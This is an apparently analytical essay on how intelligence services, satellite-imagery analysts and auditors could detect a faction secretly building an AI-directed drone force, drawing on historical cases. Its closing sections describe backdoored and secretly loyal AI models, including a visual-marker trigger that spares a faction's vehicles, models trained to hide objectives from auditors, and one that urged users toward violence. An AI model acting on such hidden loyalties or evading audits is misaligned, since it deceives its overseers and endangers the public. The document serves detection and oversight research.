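Robert Gates, then Bush's deputy national security adviser, recalled telling Bush on 17 August to take the brief seriously because the treaty gave the hardliners a last chance to act. Gates's superior, Brent Scowcroft, denied receiving any coup warning in mid-August and thought any earlier warnings had been "lost in the fog" of daily reports. Intelligence officials conceded to the Los Angeles Times that they had known too little about the plotters' plans for Bush to act.

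The CIA could explain why the hardliners would act and Popov could name them, which together would have made a fairly strong case. But according to Matlock, Gorbachev heard only Popov's warning in June, without the names.

American officials also had a reason to keep their analysis quiet. Matlock told RFE/RL's *Russia* (2006) that if they had begun predicting a coup, even in secret reports, the prediction would have leaked and made matters worse.

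### Why the warning failed

Distrust of foreigners explains little of the failure. In 1941 Stalin ignored Winston Churchill's warning of a German invasion because he suspected Britain's motives, but Gorbachev had good reason to trust Bush. Throughout 1991, American policy centered on keeping Gorbachev in office and the Soviet Union together, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Gorbachev told Matlock that Bush had proved himself a friend.

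More likely, Gorbachev mistook the plot for something he already knew about. That week Pavlov had asked parliament for some of Gorbachev's powers without his approval, and the newspapers had reported it the day before Matlock's visit. The day after the visit, Gorbachev went to parliament and had the request voted down. Matlock suspected the confusion at the time and repeated that the matter was serious, but without names he could not say how the plot differed from Pavlov's request.

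Gorbachev also judged the plotters by what he would have done in their place. He said in 2011 that a person would have to be an idiot to seize power by force at such a time, and added, "Unfortunately, they really were idiots." He and the CIA's analysts were right that the coup would fail, but its poor prospects did not stop the plotters from attempting it.

Even if Gorbachev had believed the story, he would have had difficulty checking it. He had appointed three of the four suspects, and the usual way to investigate a conspiracy was to ask the KGB. Naming Kryuchkov might have made the warning sound like a foreign attempt to split the government, as Matlock feared. But it would also have given Gorbachev a claim he could check, for example by asking an officer he trusted whether Kryuchkov and Yazov had been meeting privately. Matlock's caution was reasonable, but it left Gorbachev unable to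 confirm the warning or act on it.

The warning may have helped by accident. Popov later told Matlock that the leak might have forced Kryuchkov to stop his preparations, which could explain why the coup was so badly organised. Many of the units involved did not know their mission in advance, and the plotters made little effort to seize Yeltsin or hostile broadcasters. Popov's explanation is a guess, and the plotters may simply have been incompetent.

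Poor preparation also made the coup harder to detect. Berkowitz and Richelson contrast it with the Soviet crackdown that January in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. US intelligence had predicted the crackdown well, partly because it could see troops moving and new communications links being set up. There was much less to see before the August coup. An attack by an AI-directed force might resemble the coup more than the crackdown. Drones already stored near a country's capital would not have to move far, and nobody would have to brief them beforehand. A foreign service would then have to find the force while the faction was still building it.

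### Taiwan's nuclear programme and the CIA's informant

US intelligence discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Taiwan, and the US government stopped it. President Chiang Kai-shek began the project under the defence ministry in 1966, two years after China tested its first nuclear weapon. Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb within months if it decided to, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). Because the project belonged to the government and not to a faction, the United States had nobody in office to warn and had to make the government itself give up the project.

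The United States tried for years to stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons work without an inside source. In January 1977, American and international inspectors found signs that officials had hidden an exit port in the pond where a research reactor kept its fuel. Such a port could have let Taiwan secretly remove fuel rods and extract plutonium from them (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). The State Department demanded that Taiwan shut the reactor down and redirect its research. But according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, the United States confronted Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978 and still could not tell whether the work had stopped.

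Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and nuclear engineer, was the informant who settled the question. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* gives Chang's own account. In 1969 or 1970, while he was training in Tennessee, a stranger interested in "the nuclear power business" invited him to lunch. He declined, and later realised the man was from the CIA. After returning to Taiwan in 1977, he led work on computer codes that simulated nuclear explosions. The CIA approached him again in 1980, gave him a lie-detector test and made him a regular informant in 1984. Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* dates the contact to 1982.

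Chang met his case officer every few months in safe houses around Taipei. He photographed documents, described new projects and confirmed or corrected what the CIA had heard elsewhere. Much of the talk was about what the government was buying. Such a source can tell a foreign service what a strange purchase is for, which an invoice may not reveal.

In January 1988 the CIA took Chang, his wife and their three children to the United States. American officials planned to use his information against Taiwan's government, and it was specific enough to identify him. President Chiang Ching-kuo died that month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme. Taipei Times (2017) reports that the weapons laboratory closed within days of Chang's arrival. In the following months American specialists dismantled a plant for separating plutonium and oversaw the removal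 of heavy water and used fuel. Newspapers were reporting the story by March, and *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) noted that Taiwan had repeatedly denied planning to make nuclear weapons.

### Why it worked in Taiwan

The United States already had leverage in 1977, since Taiwan depended on it for protection against China, but it lacked evidence that Taiwan's officials could not explain away. David Albright, who wrote a book on the programme, told Cheung that its cover stories were "unbelievably good" and that Chang supplied the proof. Comparing 1977 with 1988 cannot show that the evidence alone made the difference, because Taiwan also had a new and more reform-minded president in 1988, who might have given way on weaker evidence.

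Chang's motives mattered too. He thought a Taiwanese bomb could provoke a war with China, whose leaders had threatened to use force, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 strengthened his doubts. Some Taiwanese still call him a traitor, and the military pursued him until its warrant expired in 2000. An officer who discovers a faction's drones might be easier to recruit than Chang, since he could tell himself he was defending his government. But he would have to trust a foreign power to use the information as he wished.

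The operation was also slow. Almost two decades passed between that first invitation to lunch and the end of the programme, and Chang informed regularly for the last four years. If AI let a faction build its force in a year or two with a hundred people, a foreign service would have few candidates to recruit and little time to win their trust. It would do better with an informant already in place, perhaps at a defence contractor or an AI company.

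### Peru: a useful partner

Vladimiro Montesinos, the Peruvian intelligence chief who bribed legislators and broadcasters, also worked with the CIA. The agency told Peruvian investigators that it had given his service $1 million a year from 1990 to 2000, according to officials quoted in *CIA paid millions to Montesinos*. That was about a twentieth of the service's official budget at the end of the decade, so American backing probably helped him more than the money did.

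The United States wanted Montesinos's help against drug traffickers, and its officials knew what sort of man he was. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2000) show that by October 1990 US army analysts were describing President Alberto Fujimori as "in the hip pocket" of the intelligence service. Another document contains an allegation that Montesinos supervised and took part in torture after a failed military coup in November 1992. American officials in Lima still called him "the go-to guy" in a 1999 dispatch quoted in Reuters' *U.S. documents*, while other papers contained warnings that his past made him a dangerous friend. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, concluded that Washington disregarded the reports of abuse because it considered him essential to its drug war.

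US officials were therefore watching the right man and understood much of what he was doing, but for most of the decade they did not want to expose him.

### The rifles from Jordan

In 1998 Jordanian officials asked the CIA's station chief in Amman whether the United States would object if Jordan sold 50,000 surplus AK-47 rifles to Peru's armed forces. *CIA activities in Peru* attributes this to the New York Times. At least 10,000 rifles from Jordan went instead to the FARC, a left-wing guerrilla army that the United States was helping Colombia fight.

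The CIA had a chance to notice something wrong with the deal before any rifles left Jordan. But armies normally buy rifles, and the station chief was asked about a sale between two friendly governments. To spot the problem, someone would have had to ask why Peru needed so many rifles, or check later that its soldiers had received them.

The discovery seems to have changed Washington's view of Montesinos. ICIJ's *U.S. Shrugged Off Corruption, Abuse in Service of Drug War* cites American and Peruvian sources who said the CIA decided to try to bring him down once it learned of his dealings with the FARC. Peruvian military sources said they believed the agency had leaked some of his bribery videotapes. They spoke anonymously and had not seen this happen, so their account does not settle where the tape that ruined him came from. The rifle scandal had already damaged him by the time that tape appeared.

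Montesinos denied any part in the smuggling and gave a Peruvian court the names of two CIA officers who he said could clear him. According to OODA Loop's *Peru's Montesinos on Trial for FARC Gun-Running*, investigators said when he went on trial that some evidence pointed to CIA support for him and that the agency's officers would not answer questions. Nobody has proved that the CIA knew where the rifles were going. But a foreign service that has worked closely with a suspect has another reason to stay silent, because it has its own embarrassments to hide.

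Washington tolerated Montesinos while his victims were Peruvians and apparently turned on him when he armed one of its enemies. A faction that kept its foreign partners satisfied might never give them a reason to turn on it. An investigator seeking foreign help should therefore find out what each foreign service gets from the suspects, such as intelligence, bases or arms contracts.

### A faction inside a leading AI power

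The United States was much stronger than Taiwan or Peru. If a faction arose inside a country that led the world in AI, the foreign services that might notice it would mostly belong to weaker states. No known case resembles this, so the following comparison relies on judgement.

| Condition | Allies | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the right target | They may not spy on a partner whose intelligence they rely on | They already spy on its armed forces and AI companies |
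| Recognising a faction | They know its officials and normal procedures well | They may take the force for a threat aimed at them |
| Wanting to reveal it | They could lose protection, intelligence and access to AI | They could blackmail the faction, copy its technology or wait for a crisis |
| Finding someone to believe them | They have contacts in several parties and agencies | Most officials will suspect a trick |

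Allies' warnings would be more credible, but allies are less likely to have anything to report. If their services depend on the leading power for satellite images and intercepted messages, a faction that controls that power's intelligence agencies can also decide what the allies see. Five independent services that each had a 24 percent chance of delivering a useful warning would together have a 75 percent chance, but five that shared the same intelligence and feared the same punishment might, like watchdogs under one official, do barely better than one.

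Governments also keep quiet about what they discover. A private approach, like Britain's to Moscow over biological weapons, can work if the other state's leaders are honest or can be pressured. But if the complaint goes to the faction behind the buildup, the faction learns only that it has a leak.

In 1991 the Americans could at least warn the intended victim. If the president of the leading power were the suspect, a foreign government would have to approach legislators, judges, opposition leaders or the press. Each would take a risk by listening. The president could accuse an opposition leader who met foreign spies of conspiring with them, and many citizens would find that easier to believe than a hidden drone army. A warning shortly before an election would look even more like interference.

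Disbelieving a hostile government's accusation is often sensible. Suppose officials think there is a 1 percent chance that a faction is building a force. A hostile government would accuse the faction of this 60 percent of the time if it were true, and 20 percent of the time if it were false, because such accusations are useful propaganda. After hearing the accusation, the officials should raise their estimate only to about 3 percent.

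### Why rivals might speak anyway

Self-interest could be enough to make a rival state expose such a faction, because the rival has more to fear from it than almost anyone else. A leader who commanded the world's most advanced AI weapons and no longer answered to his own legislature or courts could threaten other countries freely. Blackmailing him would be safe only while he was weak, so a rival that waited for the best moment to use its secret could wait too long. Exposure would demand far less of the rival than a war or an arms race, and it would also embarrass the leading power.

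It would not need to be trusted either, if it released facts that others could check. Suppose the rival in the example above could supply a detail that would pass an independent check 60 percent of the time if the faction were real, but only 1 percent of the time if the rival had invented the story. If the detail passed, the officials should raise their estimate that the faction is real from 1 percent to about 38 percent, which is easily enough to justify an inspection.

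Rival governments have publicized covert operations before, with mixed results. Nicaragua's government had a strong motive to embarrass Washington in 1986, but it had a wrecked cargo plane and a captured crewman to support its account. North Korea's 2024 complaint about drone flights was true, but it changed little because most South Koreans had no way to check it.

This argument is weaker if the rival expects to cooperate with the faction. A government might prefer a dictator who promised to leave its region alone over an elected president who opposed it. It might also stay silent to protect a spy, since a detail precise enough to convince strangers could also be precise enough to identify its source, as Chang's information was. A rival that wanted to be believed without endangering its spy would do best to release something anyone could confirm independently, such as the coordinates of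 a new hangar.

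## What open-source analysts can see and who controls their data

The coordinates of a new hangar can convince strangers only if someone outside government can look at the site. Open-source analysts, who work at universities, charities and newspapers or as volunteers at home, do this with material anyone can get, such as commercial satellite images, company records and shipping data. A faction can't shut them out by classifying files, because they don't use government files. But they depend on satellite companies, and in 2026 one of the main American suppliers withheld images of a war zone for about three months at its government's request.

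### How analysts search

Few analysts have time to search a whole country. One who gave each square kilometre five seconds would need about 500 hours, or twelve working weeks, to look over an area the size of Germany once. Analysts therefore narrow the search first, and the work usually goes like this:

1. Choose candidate sites. The analyst lists what the suspected force would need, such as storage with a strong power supply or empty land for test flights, and looks for places that have it.
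2. Compare images over time. An archive can show when someone cleared the ground, put up walls or laid a power line.
3. Match the changes with other records. Building permits, job advertisements, company filings, shipping records and flight data may reveal who uses the site.
4. Find a second, independent source. Another company's satellite or a photograph from a public road would count, but a newspaper that reprinted the original image would not.

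In an invented example, three large sheds appear in a dry valley between March and June. The building permit describes them as farm storage. A defence contractor advertises in the nearest town for battery technicians with security clearances, and a cargo plane from a drone maker's home airport lands nearby twice a month. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but the combination of a farm storage permit and job adverts for cleared battery technicians is odd enough to justify a question.

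A faction could interfere with any of these records, but it would have to do so in several different ways.

| Record | Who controls it | What a faction could do | What it might overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building permits | Local councils | Exempt military sites | Permits for roads and power lines outside the fence |
| Job advertisements | Contractors and recruitment websites | Hire by word of mouth | Archived copies, and employees' online CVs |
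| Company filings | Public registries | Use a front company | Suppliers' filings in other countries |
| Ship positions | Firms that collect ships' radio signals | Turn off the transmitter or send a false position | Radar satellites, which can detect silent ships |
| Flight data | Often networks of volunteers with receivers | Fly with the transmitter off | Plane spotters' photographs, foreign airport records |
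| Satellite images | Satellite companies and space agencies | Restrict what companies sell | Satellites owned by other countries |

Analysts can defeat this kind of interference by checking one record against another. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, used satellite images to track ships smuggling stolen grain, even though the ships often hid or faked their positions on tracking systems.

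Analysts can judge how busy a site is from its car parks, canteens and barracks. These are some of the more useful clues, but an automated factory would have less of all three. A large building with a heavy power supply and hardly any parking might deserve a closer look, although data centres and warehouses look much the same.

### The Chinese missile silos of 2021

In June 2021 two American researchers revealed that China was building a field of silos for intercontinental missiles near Yumen, in the north-western desert. *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos* (Warrick, 2021) reports 119 construction sites, which most later accounts round to 120. Decker Eveleth, who found the silos, had been an intern at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, according to Middlebury, the college that runs the centre.

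*Chinese ICBM Silos* (2021) explains that the search built on Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth's earlier work listing the units of China's missile force. Lewis, who directed the centre's East Asia programme, had asked Eveleth to look for patterns that matched silos China had already built in Inner Mongolia, according to *Satellite images reveal nearly 120 new missile silos in China*.

The Minnesota Star Tribune's *U.S.: China is building nuclear missile silos in desert* lists several matching features: circular excavations, long trenches for communications, and surface structures resembling the control centres at other Chinese launch sites. The silos stood in rows about two miles apart, and builders had put large inflatable tents over nearly all of them, according to Coffee or Die, a magazine about military life. The tents hid the work underneath, but rows of identical tents in an empty desert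 were themselves distinctive.

*China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (Anchorage Daily News, 2021) reports that the search took weeks. The images came from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the world's land once a day. Planet's daily images have a resolution of roughly three metres per pixel, which is too coarse to identify a car but sharp enough to show a building site. The researchers compared four months of images with ones from the previous week, according to Lendon of CNN. Using older images, Eveleth established that construction had begun in March 2020 and that most of it had taken place since February 2021.

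Published figures for the size of the field differ widely. Defense News' *US military warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* gives about 800 square kilometres, while an account of Lewis's article in Foreign Policy gives 700 square miles, or about 1,800 square kilometres. A square grid of 119 silos two miles apart would cover about 1,200 square kilometres, so both figures are plausible. Both cover only the silo field, and Eveleth would have had to search a larger area of desert to find it.

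Once analysts knew what to look for, they found more silos quickly. On 26 July the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, announced another 110 silos near Hami. The New York Times' *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China* (2021) recounts that Matt Korda had searched for the same kinds of clues. On 12 August an institute at the US Air Force's Air University disclosed a third field in Inner Mongolia, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. Builders had been working at Yumen for fifteen months before anyone published the discovery, compared with about five months at Hami.

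### Why a faction's force would be harder to find

Few secrets would be easier for an analyst to find than the silos, which were numerous, regular, permanent and out in the open. The New York Times judged that they were "clearly being built to be discovered" and that American spy satellites had probably spotted the Hami field months earlier. Analysts may therefore have been telling the public something that at least one government already knew.

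A small armed force needs far less space. Suppose a faction packs 2,000 small drones in crates half a metre square and stacks the crates five high. The stacks would cover only 100 square metres, less than half a tennis court. Even with wide aisles, they would fit in an inconspicuous building. If the faction used an existing warehouse, the images from before and after the drones arrived could be identical.

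Analysts would have a better chance of spotting anything that requires new construction or open ground, such as a factory, a data centre or a test range. But the fifteen months at Yumen are discouraging, because AI might let a faction finish in less time.

Software can compare images much faster than a person can. A program that searches for silos can learn from pictures of known silos, but nobody has pictures of a faction's hidden drone depot. A program could only search for something more general, such as new buildings near closed airspace, and it would flag many ordinary buildings. Software may therefore work best for shortening the list of candidate sites, with people checking those that remain.

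### Damage to American bases in 2026

During the 2026 war with Iran, reporters used satellite images to show that American bases had suffered far more damage than the United States government had acknowledged. In May the Washington Post reported damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites in the Gulf region.

American companies had stopped supplying recent images of the area, so the reporters began with pictures released by Iran. According to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026), they worked out the locations in 128 Iranian images and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2, a European public satellite system. They also compared the Iranian pictures with older, sharper images from Planet and found ten damaged or destroyed structures in the Planet images that the Iranian pictures did not show.

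Iran had an obvious reason to exaggerate, so the reporters treated its images as claims to test. One of them, Evan Hill, told CJR that newer Planet images would have let them analyze the damage more precisely and be fully confident that the Iranian images were real. The Pentagon inspector general's September report on the war later supported their findings. The same method would help detect images that a faction had forged with AI, because the forger would not control what a second satellite recorded.

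The reporters knew where the bases were and that Iran had attacked them. Finding an unknown site would be harder. But they showed that analysts can check their own government's account of its bases even when the government has persuaded domestic companies to withhold the best images.

### How Washington can control American images

Since 1992 every American satellite imaging company has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a civilian agency. The licence lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security, a power called shutter control. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, courts would have trouble treating such an order as press censorship because it is given to a satellite company, not a publisher. A 2020 revision of the rules requires restrictions to apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary."

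The government has never formally used shutter control, and it has several ways to get a similar result without it.

A government can buy up the supply of commercial satellite images. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, only one commercial satellite could take high-resolution images of the country, and the Pentagon bought all the time available on it.

The US government can also cut off access to images it has already bought. In March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial images bought by the US government. Ukraine was at war and had come to rely on them. An analyst who gets images through a government account could lose access just as suddenly.

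Finally, the US government can ask satellite imagery companies to limit access to their images. Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50 percent last year and is the fastest-growing part of the company. Vantor, formerly Maxar, works closely with the US government. BlackSky, a smaller company that can take 35-centimetre images, relies on speed and resolution to win American defence work, according to the space industry publication Payload. These companies might hesitate to refuse a request from an important customer, even when the law allows them to.

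### The restrictions of 2026

On 6 March, a week into the Iran war, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran and "nearby allied bases." At that point, Planet and Vantor said no government had ordered them to limit access, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

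On 4 April, Planet announced that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely (Shakil, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Reuters, 2026). Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do so voluntarily. It backdated the restriction to about 9 March and said it would release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor said the government had not contacted it, but it was already limiting who could order or buy images of areas where American and allied forces were operating (*Key Iran war photos withheld by satellite company Planet Labs*, The American Bazaar, 2026).

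In early July, Planet reopened access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March (Кенер, *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, 2026). American attacks on Iran resumed within days. By late November, the US government was again asking companies to limit images of the Middle East, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Planet's new limits also cover Gaza and southern Lebanon, where analysts use the images to assess harm to civilians (Euronews, *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról*, 2026).

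Commercial satellite companies may face stricter rules. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

Washington's stated reason for the restriction is that Iran could use the images to attack American troops. The danger is real because a recent picture can show where aircraft are parked. But CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from American companies, and Iran had other sources. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center, thought a two-week delay would have solved the targeting problem. He guessed that the longer restriction had more to do with embarrassing discoveries, such as evidence that the United States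 had probably bombed a school. Officials declined to comment, so their motive remains uncertain.

A voluntary restriction may be more useful to a faction than a formal order, because the 2020 limits on area and duration apply to orders. A company that agrees to a request can withhold imagery of a whole region for as long as it likes, and no judge has to decide whether that was necessary.

It would still be hard to hide one building this way. If a government asked companies to stop selling images of a single valley, analysts would know from the gap where to look. Militarnyi's article already includes a map of the restricted areas by the researcher Ollie Ballinger. A faction could hide its force better inside a zone that companies were already withholding for a believable reason, such as a war.

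Delays in releasing satellite images also harm a search for buildings less than they harm war reporting. An aircraft may leave within the hour, but a factory built over six months will still be there when the images come out. Once Planet reopened its archive in July, analysts could examine images from the spring of 2026. Delayed images help only if the faction has not acted before they are released.

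### Satellites outside American control

Analysts who lose access to American images can turn to European, Asian and Middle Eastern ones.

| Provider | What its images show | Cost | Who could restrict them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (European Union) | Large buildings and cleared ground, at about 10 metres per pixel | Free | The EU |
| Sentinel-1 (European Union) | Ships and changes to large structures, by radar, at night and through cloud | Free | The EU |
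| Airbus (France) | Vehicles and small buildings, at up to 30 centimetres | Low hundreds of dollars per image | France and the EU |
| Foresight (United Arab Emirates) | Fine detail by radar, at 25 centimetres | Depends on the contract | The UAE, and perhaps Finland |
| MizarVision (China) | American military activity, in images it has published | Published images are free to view | China, and US sanctions on buyers |

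Analysts can use free satellite images to decide which paid ones to buy. Monthly Airbus images of 50 sites, at $300 each, would cost $180,000 a year, more than most small research groups could spend. An analyst could instead watch all 50 sites with free Sentinel images and buy sharp images of the two or three that changed. This would catch a new factory but might miss a 10-metre shed, which is only about one pixel on Sentinel-2.

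Commercial demand helps keep these sources available. Energy traders, insurers and shipping firms turned to European companies when American ones withdrew, according to SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*. Analysts also used websites in Australia, South Korea and Germany that sell images from several satellite operators.

Foreign ownership does not guarantee independence from Washington. In May 2026 American officials asked the European Union to delay Sentinel images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. EU governments agreed only seven weeks later, in July, in the Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). The decision lists the coordinates of the affected area, roughly 100,000 square kilometres, but sets no end date. The European Commission later said the delay would last as long as necessary, according to Geoawesome's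 *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data*. The restriction was mild and the EU published it, which is much better than a private request.

Kelevitch makes a similar point about the Gulf states, which wanted their own satellites after American companies withheld images in 2026. The UAE controls what its five Foresight radar satellites image, but it made them with the Finnish company Iceye, so it may still depend on Finnish export policy. Pakistan launched its recent satellites on Chinese rockets. This mix of dependencies helps investigators because a faction would have to influence several governments that disagree about most things.

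Chinese companies are the least likely to withhold images at Washington's request. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply images of the areas that American companies won't show. But in May 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms, including MizarVision, for providing images to Iran, so an American analyst who paid one of them could be in legal trouble. China's government could also decide what the companies release, and it would be more interested in exposing an American faction than a Chinese one.

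Planet Labs, an American company, is building satellites in Berlin. Its *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin* (2026) presents the factory, with room to build up to 60 satellites a year, as a step towards European independence in space. Nobody yet knows whether Planet would keep selling images from German-built satellites if Washington wanted them withheld. Common Space, a non-profit group, hopes to avoid the problem with a satellite for journalists and aid workers, but it still needs money and a country outside American control to base the satellite in.

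### Analysts abroad and at home

China could do little to the people who exposed its silos, because they lived in the United States and used images from American satellites. If the faction were in Washington, the same analysts would live under the government they were investigating and buy images from companies that depend on that government.

A faction could prosecute analysts in its own country under secrecy laws, as Germany prosecuted journalists in the 1920s even when they had used public material. During the 2026 war, Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. Cutting analysts' funding attracts less attention than arresting them. A university research centre may depend on government grants, and officials can end a grant without mentioning the report they objected to.

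Officials could also ask a satellite company to close an analyst's account, and the company might be able to justify this under its existing contracts, which limit what customers may do. *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* explains that the Federation of American Scientists had to take down some of its silo images temporarily because Maxar did not allow customers to overlay its images on a competitor's. That was an ordinary commercial rule, but a company under pressure could enforce such rules more strictly against some customers than others.

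Analysts abroad are safer than those inside the country, but they know less. They may not recognise a local contractor's name or realise that a base with five hangars normally has two. They can't drive past the gate, and officials can call them foreign agents.

An analyst inside the country could suggest places to look, while a colleague abroad bought the images, kept copies and published the results. The analyst inside the country would still take a risk, particularly if the faction read their messages, so the two should agree on the arrangement before anyone is under suspicion.

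### What images cannot show

A satellite image can show a building and the vehicles outside it, but not who gives the orders inside. A faction's drone factory on an army base therefore looks the same as a lawful one.

Some people suggested that China's silos were windmills, although Kristensen and Korda (2021) pointed to the images and to apparent confirmations from US officials as evidence against this. The analysts also could not tell how many silos would hold missiles and how many were decoys, and the New York Times considered the possibility that the whole project was a bargaining tactic. More than a hundred silos left China's intentions unclear, so one new hangar will reveal much less. People also still disagree about the purpose of Brazil's Cachimbo shaft, even after seeing it up close.

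Images have one advantage over other evidence available to outsiders, which is that the suspects do not supply them and have to explain what is already visible. The official account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, by contrast, came from the suspects themselves.

An analyst can also supply a location, a date and a size without proving that a force is unlawful, and leave the rest to people with the power to ask questions. A legislator could ask the defence ministry which unit uses a building, who approved it and which budget paid for it. If the ministry answers, an auditor or a journalist can check the answer. A refusal would prove nothing, but a legislator with clearance can ask again in private.

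If analysts find twenty unexplained sites and a legislator matches nineteen of them to known units and approved budgets, investigators can focus on the remaining site instead of searching the whole country.

This division of work fails if nobody follows up. A faction that controls the defence committee can ignore a published list of coordinates, and publication gives it time to move the drones or prepare an explanation. An analyst with a good lead may therefore do better to give it first to an opposition legislator or a foreign newspaper, and to keep buying images of the site. If a legislator asks about the building and lorries start leaving the following night, the next image may show where they went.

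## Telling a faction's force from the state's own

Attribution, which means establishing whom a discovered force serves and under what authority it was built, is the hardest step in detecting a covert buildup. Images, invoices and serial numbers can prove that 2,000 drones exist but not whom they serve, because a loyal commander and a plotting one would store them and record their delivery in the same way. People still disagree about what Brazil's Cachimbo shafts were for, even though a shaft's shape is fixed. A drone unit's purpose is harder to establish because a new order can change it overnight.

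### Lawful purchases as cover

Governments now buy drones openly and in large numbers. Ukraine's roughly 9,000 a day is about 3.3 million a year, and a faction that diverted 2,000 drones from a programme of that size would take only 0.06 percent of the total.

A faction might not have to divert any military equipment. An official who already commands a lawful drone unit needs only a way to make it obey his unlawful orders. He could then do without the secret automated factory in Forethought's build-out argument, and without the machine tools and construction that might reveal it.

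Military software offers similar cover, because one more contract for a drone's control software would look routine. In the year to August 2023, the number of US Defense Department AI contracts rose from 254 to 657, and their potential value from $269 million to $4.3 billion, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, according to *Conflict of Interest*, by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman.

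Most drones still need human pilots, so an investigator who finds a drone force should ask who trained the pilots, who pays them and who holds the encryption keys for the radio links. As drones begin to choose their own routes and targets, investigators should also ask these questions about the software.

### Singular and secret loyalty

An AI system has singular loyalty if it is openly designed to obey one person or small group above the law or the institution. It has secret loyalty if it is secretly disposed to serve someone other than its apparent owner. Either could turn a lawful purchase into a faction's force, but they leave different evidence.

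Suppose a president buys 5,000 armed robots through an ordinary tender, and the contract requires them to obey the commander-in-chief. If the developers never train the robots to refuse his illegal orders, parliament has paid for his personal army, even though the contract sounds constitutional. A legislator with clearance could find the evidence in the specification, the training instructions and the test results. Forethought expects military systems to attract a lot of such scrutiny, but warns that leaders may override it when a rival power is threatening and the army wants the robots quickly.

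The specification for a system with a secret loyalty would look proper. Forethought describes a chief executive who has replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty on when it designs its successors, and eventually the army buys robots that share it. All the purchase records are accurate, and the generals believe they command the robots.

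A faction might not need a model that is secretly loyal to it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish secret loyalties from backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. In 2026 they judged that models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf, though models might soon be able to. Backdoors are already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and they suggest that an attacker could train autonomous weapons to spare any target with a certain visual marker. A faction could paint that marker on its own vehicles.

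*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is a mild form of divided loyalty, but it doesn't by itself prove a plot, because a model could pick up such a habit without anyone intending it.

### Whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty

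Researchers study this problem by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking someone else to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found an objective that researchers had trained into a model. According to Dillingham and colleagues, the successful teams had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, which is all that most outside auditors can do.

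Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58 percent using its best tool, a helper model that wrote many text fragments for the target to continue. It averaged 22 percent across all the tools on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the more thorough of two kinds of training against confession.

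Tools that read the models' internal activity did worse than the best questioning tools, which seems to conflict with the 2025 result. Perhaps the training data helped the 2025 teams more than the weights did. The investigator was also a fairly small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) came closest to studying the danger considered here. They trained three sizes of an open model to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to commit violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations designed to trigger it and almost never when they substituted another politician.

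Auditors who questioned these models with a fixed set of techniques found nothing, even after learning what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. Once they knew the politician's name, the best technique exposed it in 17 percent of attempts. Even that rate is useful here, because an investigator who suspects a faction usually has a list of names. Testing 20 officials against 50 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 conversations, which software can run without much difficulty. The 50 triggers would still have to include the right one.

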